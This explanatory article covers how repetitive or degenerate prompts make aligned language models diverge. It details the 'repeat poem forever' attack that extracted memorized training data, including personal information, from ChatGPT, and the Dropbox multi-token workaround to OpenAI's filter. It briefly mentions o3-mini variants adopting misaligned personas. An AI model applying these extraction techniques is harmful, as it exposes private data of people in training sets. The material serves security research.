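# Degenerate inputs that push aligned language models back toward base model behavior

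## Base models, post-training and what it means to revert

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT begin as base models. Developers then train them further to answer questions helpfully and refuse some requests. This further training is called post-training, and the resulting model is called an aligned model.

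Degenerate inputs can make an aligned model stop behaving as it was post-trained to. These inputs have little or no meaningful content, or a structure unlike ordinary conversation, such as long repetition, an empty turn or pages of filler. In the best-known case, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever. After several hundred repetitions, it began producing unrelated text, some of it copied from its training data. Their paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, describes the aim of the attack as making the model "fall back to its original language modeling objective". Whether that is a good description depends on what post-training changes and what is supposed to have returned.

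### From next-token prediction to an assistant

A language model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. During pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights over a huge body of text to raise the probability it gives to each token that came next, whether or not the text answers a question.

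Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model correctly supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example from OpenAI's GPT-3. Asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story assignments, none of them about a frog. This is a reasonable prediction, since writing prompts on the web often appear in lists.

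Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue the next-token training on prompts paired with good replies. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage when turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

The next stage is preference training, in which people or another model compare several replies to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In the classic version, developers first train a reward model to predict how much the judges would like a reply. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to train on the comparisons directly, without a separate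 reward model.

Many developers now add a further round of reinforcement learning in which an automatic check provides the reward, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline of supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization, then reinforcement learning.

Post-training usually takes less compute and data than pretraining. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reported using under 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and suggested that post-training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. The share can be larger now. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 47 days of base training and nine of post-training, though the nine days include repeated runs to find good settings.

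### A conversation as the model receives it

An aligned model still only continues a sequence of tokens. The chat template makes that sequence a conversation by adding special tokens that mark whose turn it is. *Chat templates*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used model library, gives an example exchange with Zephyr, a small chat model. The developer tells the model to talk like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting.

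The model receives all this as a single string. A marker opens the system turn, which holds the developer's instruction, and an end token closes it. A second marker opens the user's turn, which holds the question about helicopters, and another end token closes it. The string ends with the header that opens the assistant's turn. In post-training, the text after such a header was a reply by the assistant, so the most likely continuation is a reply, in this case one in pirate dialect saying that helicopters are flying machines and nobody can eat one.

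Hugging Face warns that without the header that opens the assistant's turn, a chat model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The markers are a matter of convention. Zephyr and Mistral's own chat model come from the same base model but use different markers, and each performs much worse with the wrong set.

### The objective that ties a model to its starting point

Reinforcement learning on its own would push a model toward whatever scores highest, including replies that exploit mistakes in the reward model. The standard objective therefore charges a price for moving away from the starting model. Training looks for the model that maximizes

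average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

The starting model is normally the product of supervised fine-tuning, and β sets how heavily the tuned model is penalized for moving away from it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution over next tokens lies from another. *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) calculates it by multiplying each token's probability under the tuned model by the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the token's probability under the starting model, then adding up the results.

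Suppose a reply to some harmful request can begin with only two tokens, "Sure" and "Sorry". The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a tuned model gives 0.1 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) ≈ −0.21 + 1.35 ≈ 1.15

Two identical models would score zero. The order matters, too: with the two models swapped, the figure is 1.36.

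The same numbers show how the penalty keeps a model closer to its starting point. Suppose "Sorry" gets a reward of 1, "Sure" gets 0, and β is 0.5. A model that never moves has an average reward of 0.2 and no penalty, so its net score is 0.2. The tuned model above has an average reward of 0.9 but a penalty of 0.57, so its net score is 0.33. The best model lies between them, with a probability of about 0.65 for "Sorry" and a net score of 0.41.

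The general solution, given by Rafailov and colleagues, multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the starting model toward high-reward replies. Two consequences matter for reversion: a reply that the starting model could never produce stays impossible, whatever its reward, and two replies with the same reward keep their relative odds. As β approaches zero, probability concentrates on the highest-reward replies that the starting model could produce. At exactly zero, the objective no longer refers to the starting model, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

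Real pipelines match this description only loosely. The penalty keeps the model close to the supervised fine-tuned model, which is already some distance from the base model. Ettinger and colleagues left the penalty out of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning and describe leaving it out as common practice.

A model may stay close to its starting point even without an explicit KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small Qwen model on new tasks without one. Reinforcement learning reached the same accuracy as supervised fine-tuning with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model, and did less damage to older skills. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own replies, so it mostly reweights what was already likely, while supervised fine-tuning can pull a model arbitrarily far toward someone else's text. They also report that the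 KL divergence predicts how much a model forgets. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found only a moderate correlation (0.52) between the two, so a small divergence does not guarantee that the model has kept everything else it learned.

For degenerate inputs, the important detail is probably that both the reward and the penalty are averages over the training prompts. If those prompts include nothing like a single word repeated six hundred times, the objective neither rewards good behavior on such an input nor penalizes drift there. The model's response then depends on how its training generalized.

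### Four things that go by the name of reversion

Strictly, an aligned model reverts when its behavior becomes measurably closer to that of its base model. People use "reversion" and "falling back" to describe four different changes.

The most literal sense of reverting is that the model continues a text instead of replying to it, as GPT-3 did with the frog. Another is that it emits memorized text, which means copying training data verbatim, usually for at least 50 tokens in most studies. The two can occur together, but memorized text is rare even in base models. In the open models that Nasr and colleagues sampled, it made up roughly 0.1% to 1% of the output. A model could therefore revert entirely to continuing text and still show no copied passage in a modest sample.

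A third change is that the model stops refusing. This change matters most for safety, but it is weak evidence that the model has reverted to base model behavior. If a model answers a harmful question directly, with clear steps and a polite closing line, it has lost its refusals, but everything else about the reply comes from post-training. A base model might as easily have produced five more questions, or a forum argument about the first one.

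The InstructGPT results show the same split between following instructions and refusing harmful ones. When Ouyang and colleagues explicitly told the models to write something toxic, InstructGPT produced much more toxic output than GPT-3 because it followed instructions better. In its announcement, OpenAI treated reliable refusal as a separate, open research problem.

The last change is the loss of the assistant's character. A language model can write as many characters, or personas, and the trained assistant is one of them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined versions of OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The original model's reasoning often mentioned its role as ChatGPT. When researchers rewarded versions of the model for bad advice, their reasoning sometimes mentioned another persona instead, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT".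 These versions still gave advice, so they had moved away from the assistant's character but kept the habit of answering, which is close to the reverse of what a base model would show.

### The comparison that a claim of reversion needs

Showing that a degenerate input makes an aligned model revert requires three measurements on the same scale: the aligned model on ordinary input, the aligned model on the degenerate input, and the true base model on that same degenerate input. Comparing the first two shows whether the input changed the aligned model's behavior, and adding the third shows whether the change was toward the base model. If the aligned model's behavior has changed without getting closer to the base model's, the model has broken down or taken on some other character rather than reverted.

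A drop in refusals can be misleading without the base model's score for comparison. *Representational Inertia* (2026) reports an experiment on six pairs of base and aligned models. The researchers inserted a base model's internal activations partway through its aligned counterpart and checked whether the aligned model still refused. Qwen-2.5-14B's refusal score dropped the least, but it fell all the way to its base model's score, which was already high. Without that comparison, Qwen would seem to have the sturdiest safety training of the six. For free-form answers, the researchers also had their automatic grader label degenerate output separately, so that garbage would not be counted as harmful.

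Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into the later part of Olmo 3's base training to prepare for post-training. A current base model may thus already act somewhat like an assistant, which would make a high score for a base model less surprising. Researchers therefore have to measure the behavior to which an aligned model would revert separately for each model family. They must also decide whether "the same input" includes the chat markers, which may not have appeared in a base model's training data.

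The same logic applies when training, rather than the input, weakens alignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares the probabilities that a base model, its aligned version and a version misaligned by narrow fine-tuning assign to the same harmful replies.

The third measurement is often unavailable. OpenAI never released the base model behind the ChatGPT that Nasr and colleagues attacked, so for some tests they used gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that had also been through alignment training but was not conversational. Qwen 3 32B, a widely used open-weight model, also has no public base version. Fully open model families are much better suited to this work. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses three base models from the OLMo and Apertus projects, whose developers published a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Researchers can use those checkpoints to test which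 stage a model has reverted to, as well as whether it has reverted.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that an odd input could expose base model behavior fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named in *LIMA*. According to this hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can write like a forum thread, a legal notice or a helpful expert, and on this view post-training mainly selects the helpful expert's style.

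To test the idea, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on just 1,000 selected prompts and replies, with no reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated its replies as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Google Bard's in 58%. Only 13 of the training examples showed a full or partial refusal. The model still responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

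In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) object that the hypothesis doesn't precisely define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats". Supporters have variously cited how few examples adaptation needs, how few parameters it has to change, and how much a good prompt can achieve alone. Critics have replied that performance on many tasks keeps rising with much more post-training.

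Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task with access to the model's weights. Under the hypothesis, a pretrained model makes this program very short for many complex tasks. For some of their tasks, a program of about 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, so the result does not directly concern refusals.

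Neither paper tested degenerate inputs, but if post-training mostly selects a format, as the hypothesis holds, an input that removes the cues for that format should bring out behavior close to the base model's. If an aligned model kept replying as an assistant, and refusing, after both the template and the content were removed, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

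## Repeating one word and the leak of training data

The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT is the best-documented case of a degenerate input pushing an aligned model out of its assistant role. Nasr and colleagues discovered the effect in July 2023, told OpenAI at the end of August and published their study 90 days later. They attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. The team later published a revised version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The main experiment is the same in both versions, but some of the numbers and the description of the comparison model changed.

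### Recognizing copied text

OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data, so outsiders cannot look up whether a passage was in it. In earlier work on GPT-2, researchers searched Google by hand for suspicious passages and confirmed about 600 copies. Nasr and colleagues instead built a substitute for the unpublished data by merging four of the largest public training datasets (The Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma) into a nine-terabyte corpus of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text.

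To search the corpus quickly, the researchers built a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. Because the list is sorted, a program can find a phrase by checking the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeating. The array took up 45 terabytes. Building it and running all the searches took three weeks on one very large machine.

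The researchers counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words. To choose that length, they looked for chance overlaps in news articles newer than the datasets. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that figure to be safe. They also excluded repetitive matches, such as runs of blank space or lists of numbers.

A match proves only that the text was already public, but the only plausible explanation is that OpenAI trained on it, since long exact copies do not arise by chance and the model could not look anything up. The method is much more likely to miss a copy than to report a false one. When the researchers checked 494 outputs by hand with Google, they found 150 nearly word for word on the web, while the corpus contained only 70.

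### A chat model that seemed to leak almost nothing

Before trying repetition, the researchers ran the usual test for memorized text. They gave a model five consecutive tokens from a random place in Wikipedia, let it continue, and then did the same with other snippets. Among the open base models, the share of output tokens that were part of a copied passage ranged from 0.031% for OPT 1.3B to 1.4% for RedPajama 7B.

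A chat model is harder to test this way because the chat template keeps it from continuing the user's text. Nasr and colleagues therefore prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo to write out the five tokens and then continue. In one example, it wrote the tokens followed by a greeting and an offer to help. Of the 50 million tokens it generated, only 0.02% belonged to a copied passage, a smaller share than for OPT 1.3B. For GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related non-conversational model, the share was 0.85%, about 40 times as high.

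Either GPT-3.5 Turbo had memorized very little, or its post-training kept memorized text from coming out. Llama 2 is useful here because Meta released both a base version and a chat version. Nasr and colleagues took 1,000 completions from each of the 70-billion-parameter versions. Copied text made up 4.11% of the tokens in the base model's output and none of those in the chat model's. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on the same pair and found copied passages in 43 of 500 outputs from the base model and in none from the chat model.

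Llama 2 Chat started as the base model, so it began with everything the base model had memorized. Chat training clearly stops most copying on ordinary prompts, but these comparisons cannot show whether the memorized text is still in the weights.

### What the repeated word brought out

The prompt asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to repeat a word forever and supplied 50 copies of the word to start from. Nasr and colleagues call the model's response divergence, meaning that it first performs a repetitive task correctly, then stops doing the task but keeps generating text. The instruction to repeat the word forever was not essential, since divergence often came after fewer than 200 repetitions.

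Most of what followed was nonsense, but a small part was copied exactly from the training data. The first version of the study reports extracting more than 10,000 different memorized passages with $200 of queries, and the 2025 version reports 27,171. The two figures are compatible because the first is only a minimum, and the 2025 introduction still uses it. Both versions use the same budget, model and prompt, so the higher number probably reflects a fuller count rather than a stronger attack.

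Both versions put the rate of copying at about 150 times the baseline. With a baseline of 0.02%, that is roughly 3% of output tokens. The multiplier is uncertain because the baseline came out higher when the researchers measured it again for a different experiment in the 2025 version. With only 1,000 completions per model, they got 0.08% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 2.48% for the instruct model. By those figures, the attack raises copying by a factor of about 40, which is still large, and the chat model under attack leaks only slightly more than the instruct model does on ordinary prompts.

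The model output more than 93% of the memorized passages only once. The longest, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters, and several hundred exceeded 1,000. The copied text included code, the full abstract of a paper in *Nature*, alphabetical lists of countries, and web addresses and account identifiers so random that the model could not have produced them by chance. Some passages combined two sources, such as the texts of two common software licenses.

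The versions also differ on how often the model leaked personal information. The first version reports memorized personal information in 16.9% of about 15,000 outputs, while the later one reports phone numbers or email addresses in 9.5% of 15,309. The earlier count also covered postal addresses, social media handles, names and birthdays, and the researchers used a language model to help find them.

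Nasr and colleagues also estimated how much training data they could have extracted with a larger budget. Their statistical method uses how often each passage has appeared so far to estimate how likely the next one is to be new. It gave a lower bound of 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences. They warn against relying on that number because the same method needed far more data to give accurate results for GPT-Neo 6B, an open base model. If GPT-3.5 Turbo followed GPT-Neo's pattern, the total would be hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. The two models are quite different, so this estimate is better read as an order of magnitude.

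### Why the choice of word mattered

In the first version, Nasr and colleagues report that the attack worked only with words that are a single token in the model's vocabulary. When asked to repeat a word of more than one token, GPT-3.5 Turbo either kept repeating it or replied that the exercise would not be productive. It never drifted into other text after it started repeating the word.

Even among single-token words, the model emitted training data over 164 times as often with "company" as with "know". Some words caused divergence less often, and some led to less copying even when the model did diverge.

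OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the researchers measured them in the instruct model instead. After about 250 repetitions of a single token, the probability of another repetition fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand repetitions. The researchers had no firm explanation, but one of their suggestions was that a long run of one token has an effect inside the model similar to that of the special token that separates documents in pretraining.

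The rule about single tokens may be less strict than it first seemed. Cooper (2024), who co-wrote the study, writes in the dissertation *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* that repeating a single token almost always causes divergence, while repeating two or three tokens has more variable results.

The repeated word also influenced the text the model produced after it diverged. Prompts with "book" or "poem" produced paragraphs from novels and entire poems, including "The Raven", and obscene words tended to produce obscene text. The model was therefore not simply starting a new document from nothing.

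### Hidden by post-training, but not erased

The attack gave the researchers their first set of passages that GPT-3.5 Turbo had certainly memorized. They took the 1,000 longest of these, gave the model each passage without its last 50 tokens, and checked whether it could supply the ending.

The chat model produced the exact ending in 3.5% of cases and came close in another 4%. The instruct model produced the exact ending in 75% of cases and came within five words in 84%.

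Nasr and colleagues conclude that a passage both models can reproduce most likely comes from pretraining, since OpenAI probably fine-tuned the two models on different data. They also conclude that post-training changed when the chat model would produce the passages but left them in its weights. The chat model failed to complete more than 90% of them when prompted normally, yet it had already written every one under the attack. The researchers find this unsurprising, since pretraining is usually far longer than fine-tuning and models take a long time to forget what they have memorized.

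It is less clear what was keeping the model from producing the text. Developers train models to refuse some requests for training data, but the chat format may account for much of the gap. In one example, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the opening of a memorized passage about the BBC, cut off just before the number of staff, and asked it to continue. Its reply was an apology that the user had not provided complete information about the BBC's staff. The model seems to have mistaken the fragment for a question rather than refused to reveal training data.

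The 1,000 passages are also a selected group, because each had already come out once. The test therefore cannot show that post-training leaves all memorized text intact, only that failing to get a passage out of a model is weak evidence that the passage is gone. The researchers saw the same thing in GPT-Neo 6B, which has had no chat training. Several hundred billion tokens of its output from random prompts contained only about 35% of the passages it could complete when given their openings.

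This is the study's most practical result for anyone testing a model before release. A developer who ran the standard tests on the chat model alone would have concluded that it leaked less than any comparable model, when it actually leaked the most of any model the researchers had studied. The 2025 version adds a separate fine-tuning attack, which trained the model further instead of giving it an odd prompt, and which also released memorized text.

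### Did ChatGPT behave like a base model?

Nasr and colleagues write in their introduction that the attack causes GPT-3.5 Turbo to "behave like a base language model". The completion test supports only the narrower claim that the model retained text from pretraining and that repetition could make it output some of that text. It does not show that the model's behavior as a whole became more like that of its base model, which OpenAI never released.

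The instruct model is an imperfect stand-in for the base model. In the first version of the paper, a figure caption calls it the base model, but the main text describes it as still aligned, though closer to a base model because it is not conversational. The 2025 version describes it as instruction-tuned in one place and as not aligned in another. It had clearly been through some post-training. Its 0.85% figure also comes from prompts using Wikipedia snippets, not repeated words. The claim that ChatGPT under attack leaked three times as much as "the base model" therefore compares ChatGPT on a degenerate input with a different, instruction-tuned model on ordinary input.

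The nonsense is hard to interpret for a similar reason. A base model might also produce pages of nonsense after several hundred copies of the same word, even though it usually continues a snippet of Wikipedia with readable text. To judge whether the nonsense is base model behavior, it is useful to compare it with the output of base models given the same kind of prompt.

Nasr and colleagues ran that comparison on 12 open models. All of them diverged, with a rate of 32.3% for OPT 1.3B and 85.3% for the similarly sized Pythia 1.4B. But they almost never diverged into memorized text, which happened in under 0.05% of cases for two Pythia models and under 0.14% for LLaMA 65B. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 70 of the 494 outputs that the researchers checked by hand, or 14%, contained text from the corpus. The researchers may have selected and counted the two sets of outputs slightly differently, but that would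 not explain a hundredfold gap.

Ko and colleagues found much the same with a larger and newer base model. They gave Llama 2 70B 500 repetition prompts, and it diverged on 78% of them. Only one of the 500 outputs contained a copied passage, compared with 43 when they used Wikipedia snippets, so repetition extracted much less memorized text from this model than ordinary prompting did. They got no copied passages from Llama 2 Chat or the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. This is weak evidence about the effect of alignment, because zero out of 500 is hardly different from one.

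A model given a repetition prompt may keep repeating, diverge into meaningless text, or, rarely, diverge into a memorized passage. Before memorized passages, the researchers saw a sustained rise in entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In one case, Llama 2 70B repeated the euro sign, went through a stretch of high uncertainty, and then produced "The Lord is my shepherd". Copied passages seemed to occur only when entropy was high, though high entropy did not always lead to one. When the researchers designed prompts to keep entropy high, 22.2% of outputs from the same model contained a copied passage.

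Base models also diverge from repetitive tasks, and they have no assistant training to lose, so divergence alone is not a sign that post-training has been undone. GPT-3.5 Turbo was unusual in how often it diverged into memorized text.

Nasr and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same data many times, which is known to increase memorization. In their own tests, models trained for more passes over their data emitted a larger share of it. This might explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo memorized so much, but probably not why repetition was so effective at extracting it. Llama 2 70B has also memorized a lot, as the Wikipedia snippets showed, but repetition extracted almost none of it.

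The original phrase describes the style of the output reasonably well. After diverging, GPT-3.5 Turbo stopped addressing a user and sometimes wrote the kind of text found on web pages. But the phrase goes beyond the evidence if it means that the attack restored the base model's behavior, and the open base models are some evidence against that claim.

### Filters, workarounds and newer models

By the time the study came out, OpenAI had begun to block prompts that repeated a single token many times. The block did not remove the memorized text from the model or fix its tendency to diverge.

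Security engineers at Dropbox soon found a way around it. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes how they filled prompts with thousands of copies of a two-token string. In January 2024, one such prompt led GPT-3.5 to reproduce parts of the documentation for a programming tool whose name appeared in the string. Another led GPT-4 to write out a passage from Genesis. Nasr and colleagues had not gotten their own attack to work on GPT-4.

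The evidence for memorization is weaker here than in the original study, though the results are hard to dismiss as coincidence. The longest matching stretch that Breitenbach and Wood list from the documentation is 43 tokens, which is below the 50-token criterion but well above the 25 tokens that might occur by chance. The Genesis passage was close to a particular 2016 edition of the Bible but not identical, and it did not appear every time. Both texts are widely copied online.

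They also seem to contradict the finding that only single tokens work. The difference may lie in where the repetition occurs. The original prompts contained 50 copies of a word and left the model to write the rest, while the Dropbox prompts contained thousands of copies before the model wrote anything. The result fit the earlier finding when Breitenbach and Wood instead asked GPT-4 to repeat a two-token phrase forever. The model did so for more than 10,700 tokens without diverging, until the connection timed out.

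In other experiments, repetition disrupted the model without releasing recognizable training data. The Dropbox engineers placed 16,000 copies of the word "dog" between two questions. GPT-3.5 ignored the first question and answered the second, about the meaning of life, by repeating one short sentence until it reached the length limit. This resembled neither a base model continuing a document nor an assistant's normal behavior.

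Dropbox reported its findings to OpenAI on January 24, 2024. By January 29, OpenAI was also blocking repeated strings of several tokens and had added a time limit for very long requests.

Google's models also tend to diverge. Nasr and colleagues collected 3,750 outputs from Gemini 1.5 Pro for $113. The model diverged in 44% of them, and 0.35% of the tokens in the divergent outputs were copied from 23 training documents.

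Google later ran a test of the same size on newer models, using 125 single-token characters. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite diverged about 69% of the time, and the Gemini 2.5 models about 59%. Otherwise, they often refused to repeat the character or misunderstood the request. Roughly 0.2% of the text from divergent outputs was memorized, much of it boilerplate code or web content.

Newer Gemini models thus diverged more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but slightly less of what they then wrote was copied from training data. Better post-training may explain the second change, but the newer models may also have had less memorized text to leak. Google found that the Gemini 2 models were much less likely than earlier ones to complete passages from their training data when given the openings. Less memorization helps protect the people whose data a model was trained on, but it doesn't stop the model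 from diverging.

These rates cover models only up to Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list several later generations, up to Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. The rates rose from 44% to 69% and then fell to 59%, which gives little basis for guessing how often the latest models diverge.

Repetition has become a routine security test. Garak, a program that scans language models for known weaknesses, includes a probe that asks a model to repeat a string many times. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists a run in which Gemma 3n E4B, a small open model from Google, passed 35 of 36 attempts. The probe checks only whether the model diverges, so a failure doesn't show that any of the resulting text came from training data.

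## Why long repetition disrupts a transformer

The models that diverge on repeated words are transformers, a kind of neural network that combines information from different tokens through an operation called attention. A long run of one token interferes with attention. The repeated tokens outweigh the instructions at the start of the prompt, and the model's internal representations of tokens deep in the run resemble that of the first token of a new text.

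### How attention works

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token in its input. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block adds information from other tokens to each hidden state, and a feed-forward block then transforms each hidden state separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's hidden state to compute probabilities for the next token.

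An attention block contains many heads that work in parallel. Each head computes three vectors from every hidden state: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the head compares that token's query with the key of every token j up to and including i. The score s_j is the dot product of the two vectors, divided by the square root of their length. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

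weight of token j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_i))

The head outputs the average of the value vectors, using these weights. For example, if a head gives three tokens scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 79%, 11% and 11%.

Three features of this formula matter for repetition. The weights sum to one, no weight is exactly zero, and the sum stops at token i because a token cannot attend to later tokens. The first token can therefore attend only to itself.

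### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it has to distribute all of its attention even when no earlier token is useful. Trained models usually put most of the excess on the first token, whatever that token is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*.

The researchers found the effect while trying to run models on endless text. To save memory, they kept only the most recent 1,024 tokens. Once the first tokens dropped out, the perplexity of Llama 2 13B rose to 5,158. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text and corresponds roughly to the number of equally likely next tokens. When the researchers kept the first four tokens along with the most recent 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so their position mattered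 far more than their content.

The first token in a model's input is usually a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. In a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, it receives almost 80% of all attention, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* They argue that this is useful because it limits how much the model mixes information between tokens. Every attention block averages information across tokens, and too much averaging over many layers would make the hidden states hard to tell apart. The BOS token tends to have a small value vector, so a head that attends to it changes the hidden state very little.

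One attention head in Gemma 7B, a small Google model, attends strongly to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the BOS token. Barbero's team also changed one word of a prompt to the same model and found that the change spread much further through the hidden states when they had removed the BOS token.

Developers can also design transformers that work without sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models and added a gate that can scale down a head's output directly. The sinks disappeared in the best versions, with little effect on perplexity. Most existing models have no such gate, though, and Xiao's results show that they can fail badly when something disturbs their sinks.

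### How repetition dilutes the prompt

Suppose a prompt begins with k tokens of instructions, followed by n copies of one word. If an attention head scores every token equally, the instructions receive k/(k + n) of its attention. With 20 tokens of instructions and 1,000 copies, that is 20/1,020, or about 2%.

Real heads can favor the instructions. If each of their tokens scores higher than each copy by a margin m, their share becomes

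k × exp(m) / (k × exp(m) + n)

A margin of 2 gives each instruction token about 7.4 times the weight of a copy. The table shows the total share for 20 instruction tokens.

| Copies of the word | Equal scores | Margin of 2 | Margin of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.7% | 59.6% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 12.9% | 52.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 9.8% |

A fixed margin delays the dilution but cannot prevent it. To keep the share constant, the margin would have to grow by about 2.3 every time the number of copies increased tenfold. It cannot grow forever, because a trained model's fixed weights and finite vocabulary limit how far apart the scores can be. Veličković and colleagues (2024) proved that attention must therefore flatten out as the input gets long enough, and Barbero and colleagues build on that proof.

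In a chat model, the diluted tokens include the user's request, any system message and the chat markers. But dilution alone does not explain divergence. After a thousand copies of "poem", a model would seem likely to predict another "poem" even if the instruction to repeat it no longer had any influence.

### Why a thousand copies can look like one

Attention averages value vectors, so a thousand identical vectors give the same output as one. Once the instructions have little weight in that average, a head's output at the end of the run is almost what it would be if the repeated word stood alone.

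*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about inputs that consist of a fixed prefix followed by n copies of a token x. As n grows without limit, the model's representation of the last copy converges to its representation of x when x is the entire input.

The proof starts with one layer. Let v be the value vector of x. Every copy contributes v, so the attention output differs from v only because of the prefix. The bound on the scores means that no prefix token can have a weight above exp(δ)/n, where δ is a constant that depends on the model. If no value vector is longer than r, the difference from v is at most

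2 × r × k × exp(δ) / n

Doubling the number of copies halves this bound. The feed-forward block can magnify a small difference only by a limited factor, so the layer's output converges too. The proof extends this result to any number of layers by induction.

This result describes the limit, and exp(δ) could be so large that no practical input comes close. Yona and colleagues therefore tested the first attention layer of Llama 2. They gave it a short prefix followed by up to 500 copies of "cat", "dog", "the" or "bla", and compared the output with the layer's output for the same word alone. The two outputs were already visibly converging within 500 copies.

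The theorem also assumes that position affects only the queries and keys. This is true of rotary position embeddings, which Llama, Mistral and most other recent open models use. GPT-2 doesn't meet this assumption because it adds a position vector to the hidden state, so two copies of a word start with different hidden states.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports the share of attention heads in which the first token received more than 30% of the attention on average. On ordinary text, the share was 92% for Llama 2 7B and 77% for GPT-2 XL. When the input was a single token repeated from the start, it fell to zero for Llama 2 but only to 62% for GPT-2 XL. In Llama 2, every copy had the same hidden state as the first, so the attention that normally goes to the first token was spread over all of them.

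OpenAI has not published the architecture of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the original ChatGPT attack, so it is unclear whether the theorem applies to it.

### The circuit that marks the first token

Yona and colleagues also traced how a sink forms inside Llama 2 7B, and found that repeated words set off the same process.

The process starts in the first attention layer. For any given token, the query and key vectors in this layer are nearly at right angles, so heads mostly attend to tokens other than the one they are updating. The first token has no others available and must attend to itself. This gives it an output unlike that of later tokens, which serves as a mark. The difference is so clear that one neuron in the following feed-forward block separates first tokens from all others perfectly. (A neuron here is a single unit that responds to some pattern in the hidden state and adds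 a fixed vector to it, scaled by the strength of the response.)

In the second layer, two more neurons respond to the mark and add very large values to the token's hidden state. Later layers then give that token a large share of their attention.

This mechanism fails on long repetition because the first layer detects whether a token has had anything different to attend to, not its position. Tokens late in a long run of copies have had almost nothing different to attend to, so they get the same mark as the first token, activate the same two neurons and become attention sinks too. In the middle layers of Llama 2, repeated copies of "the" received about as much attention as the first token of a normal sentence.

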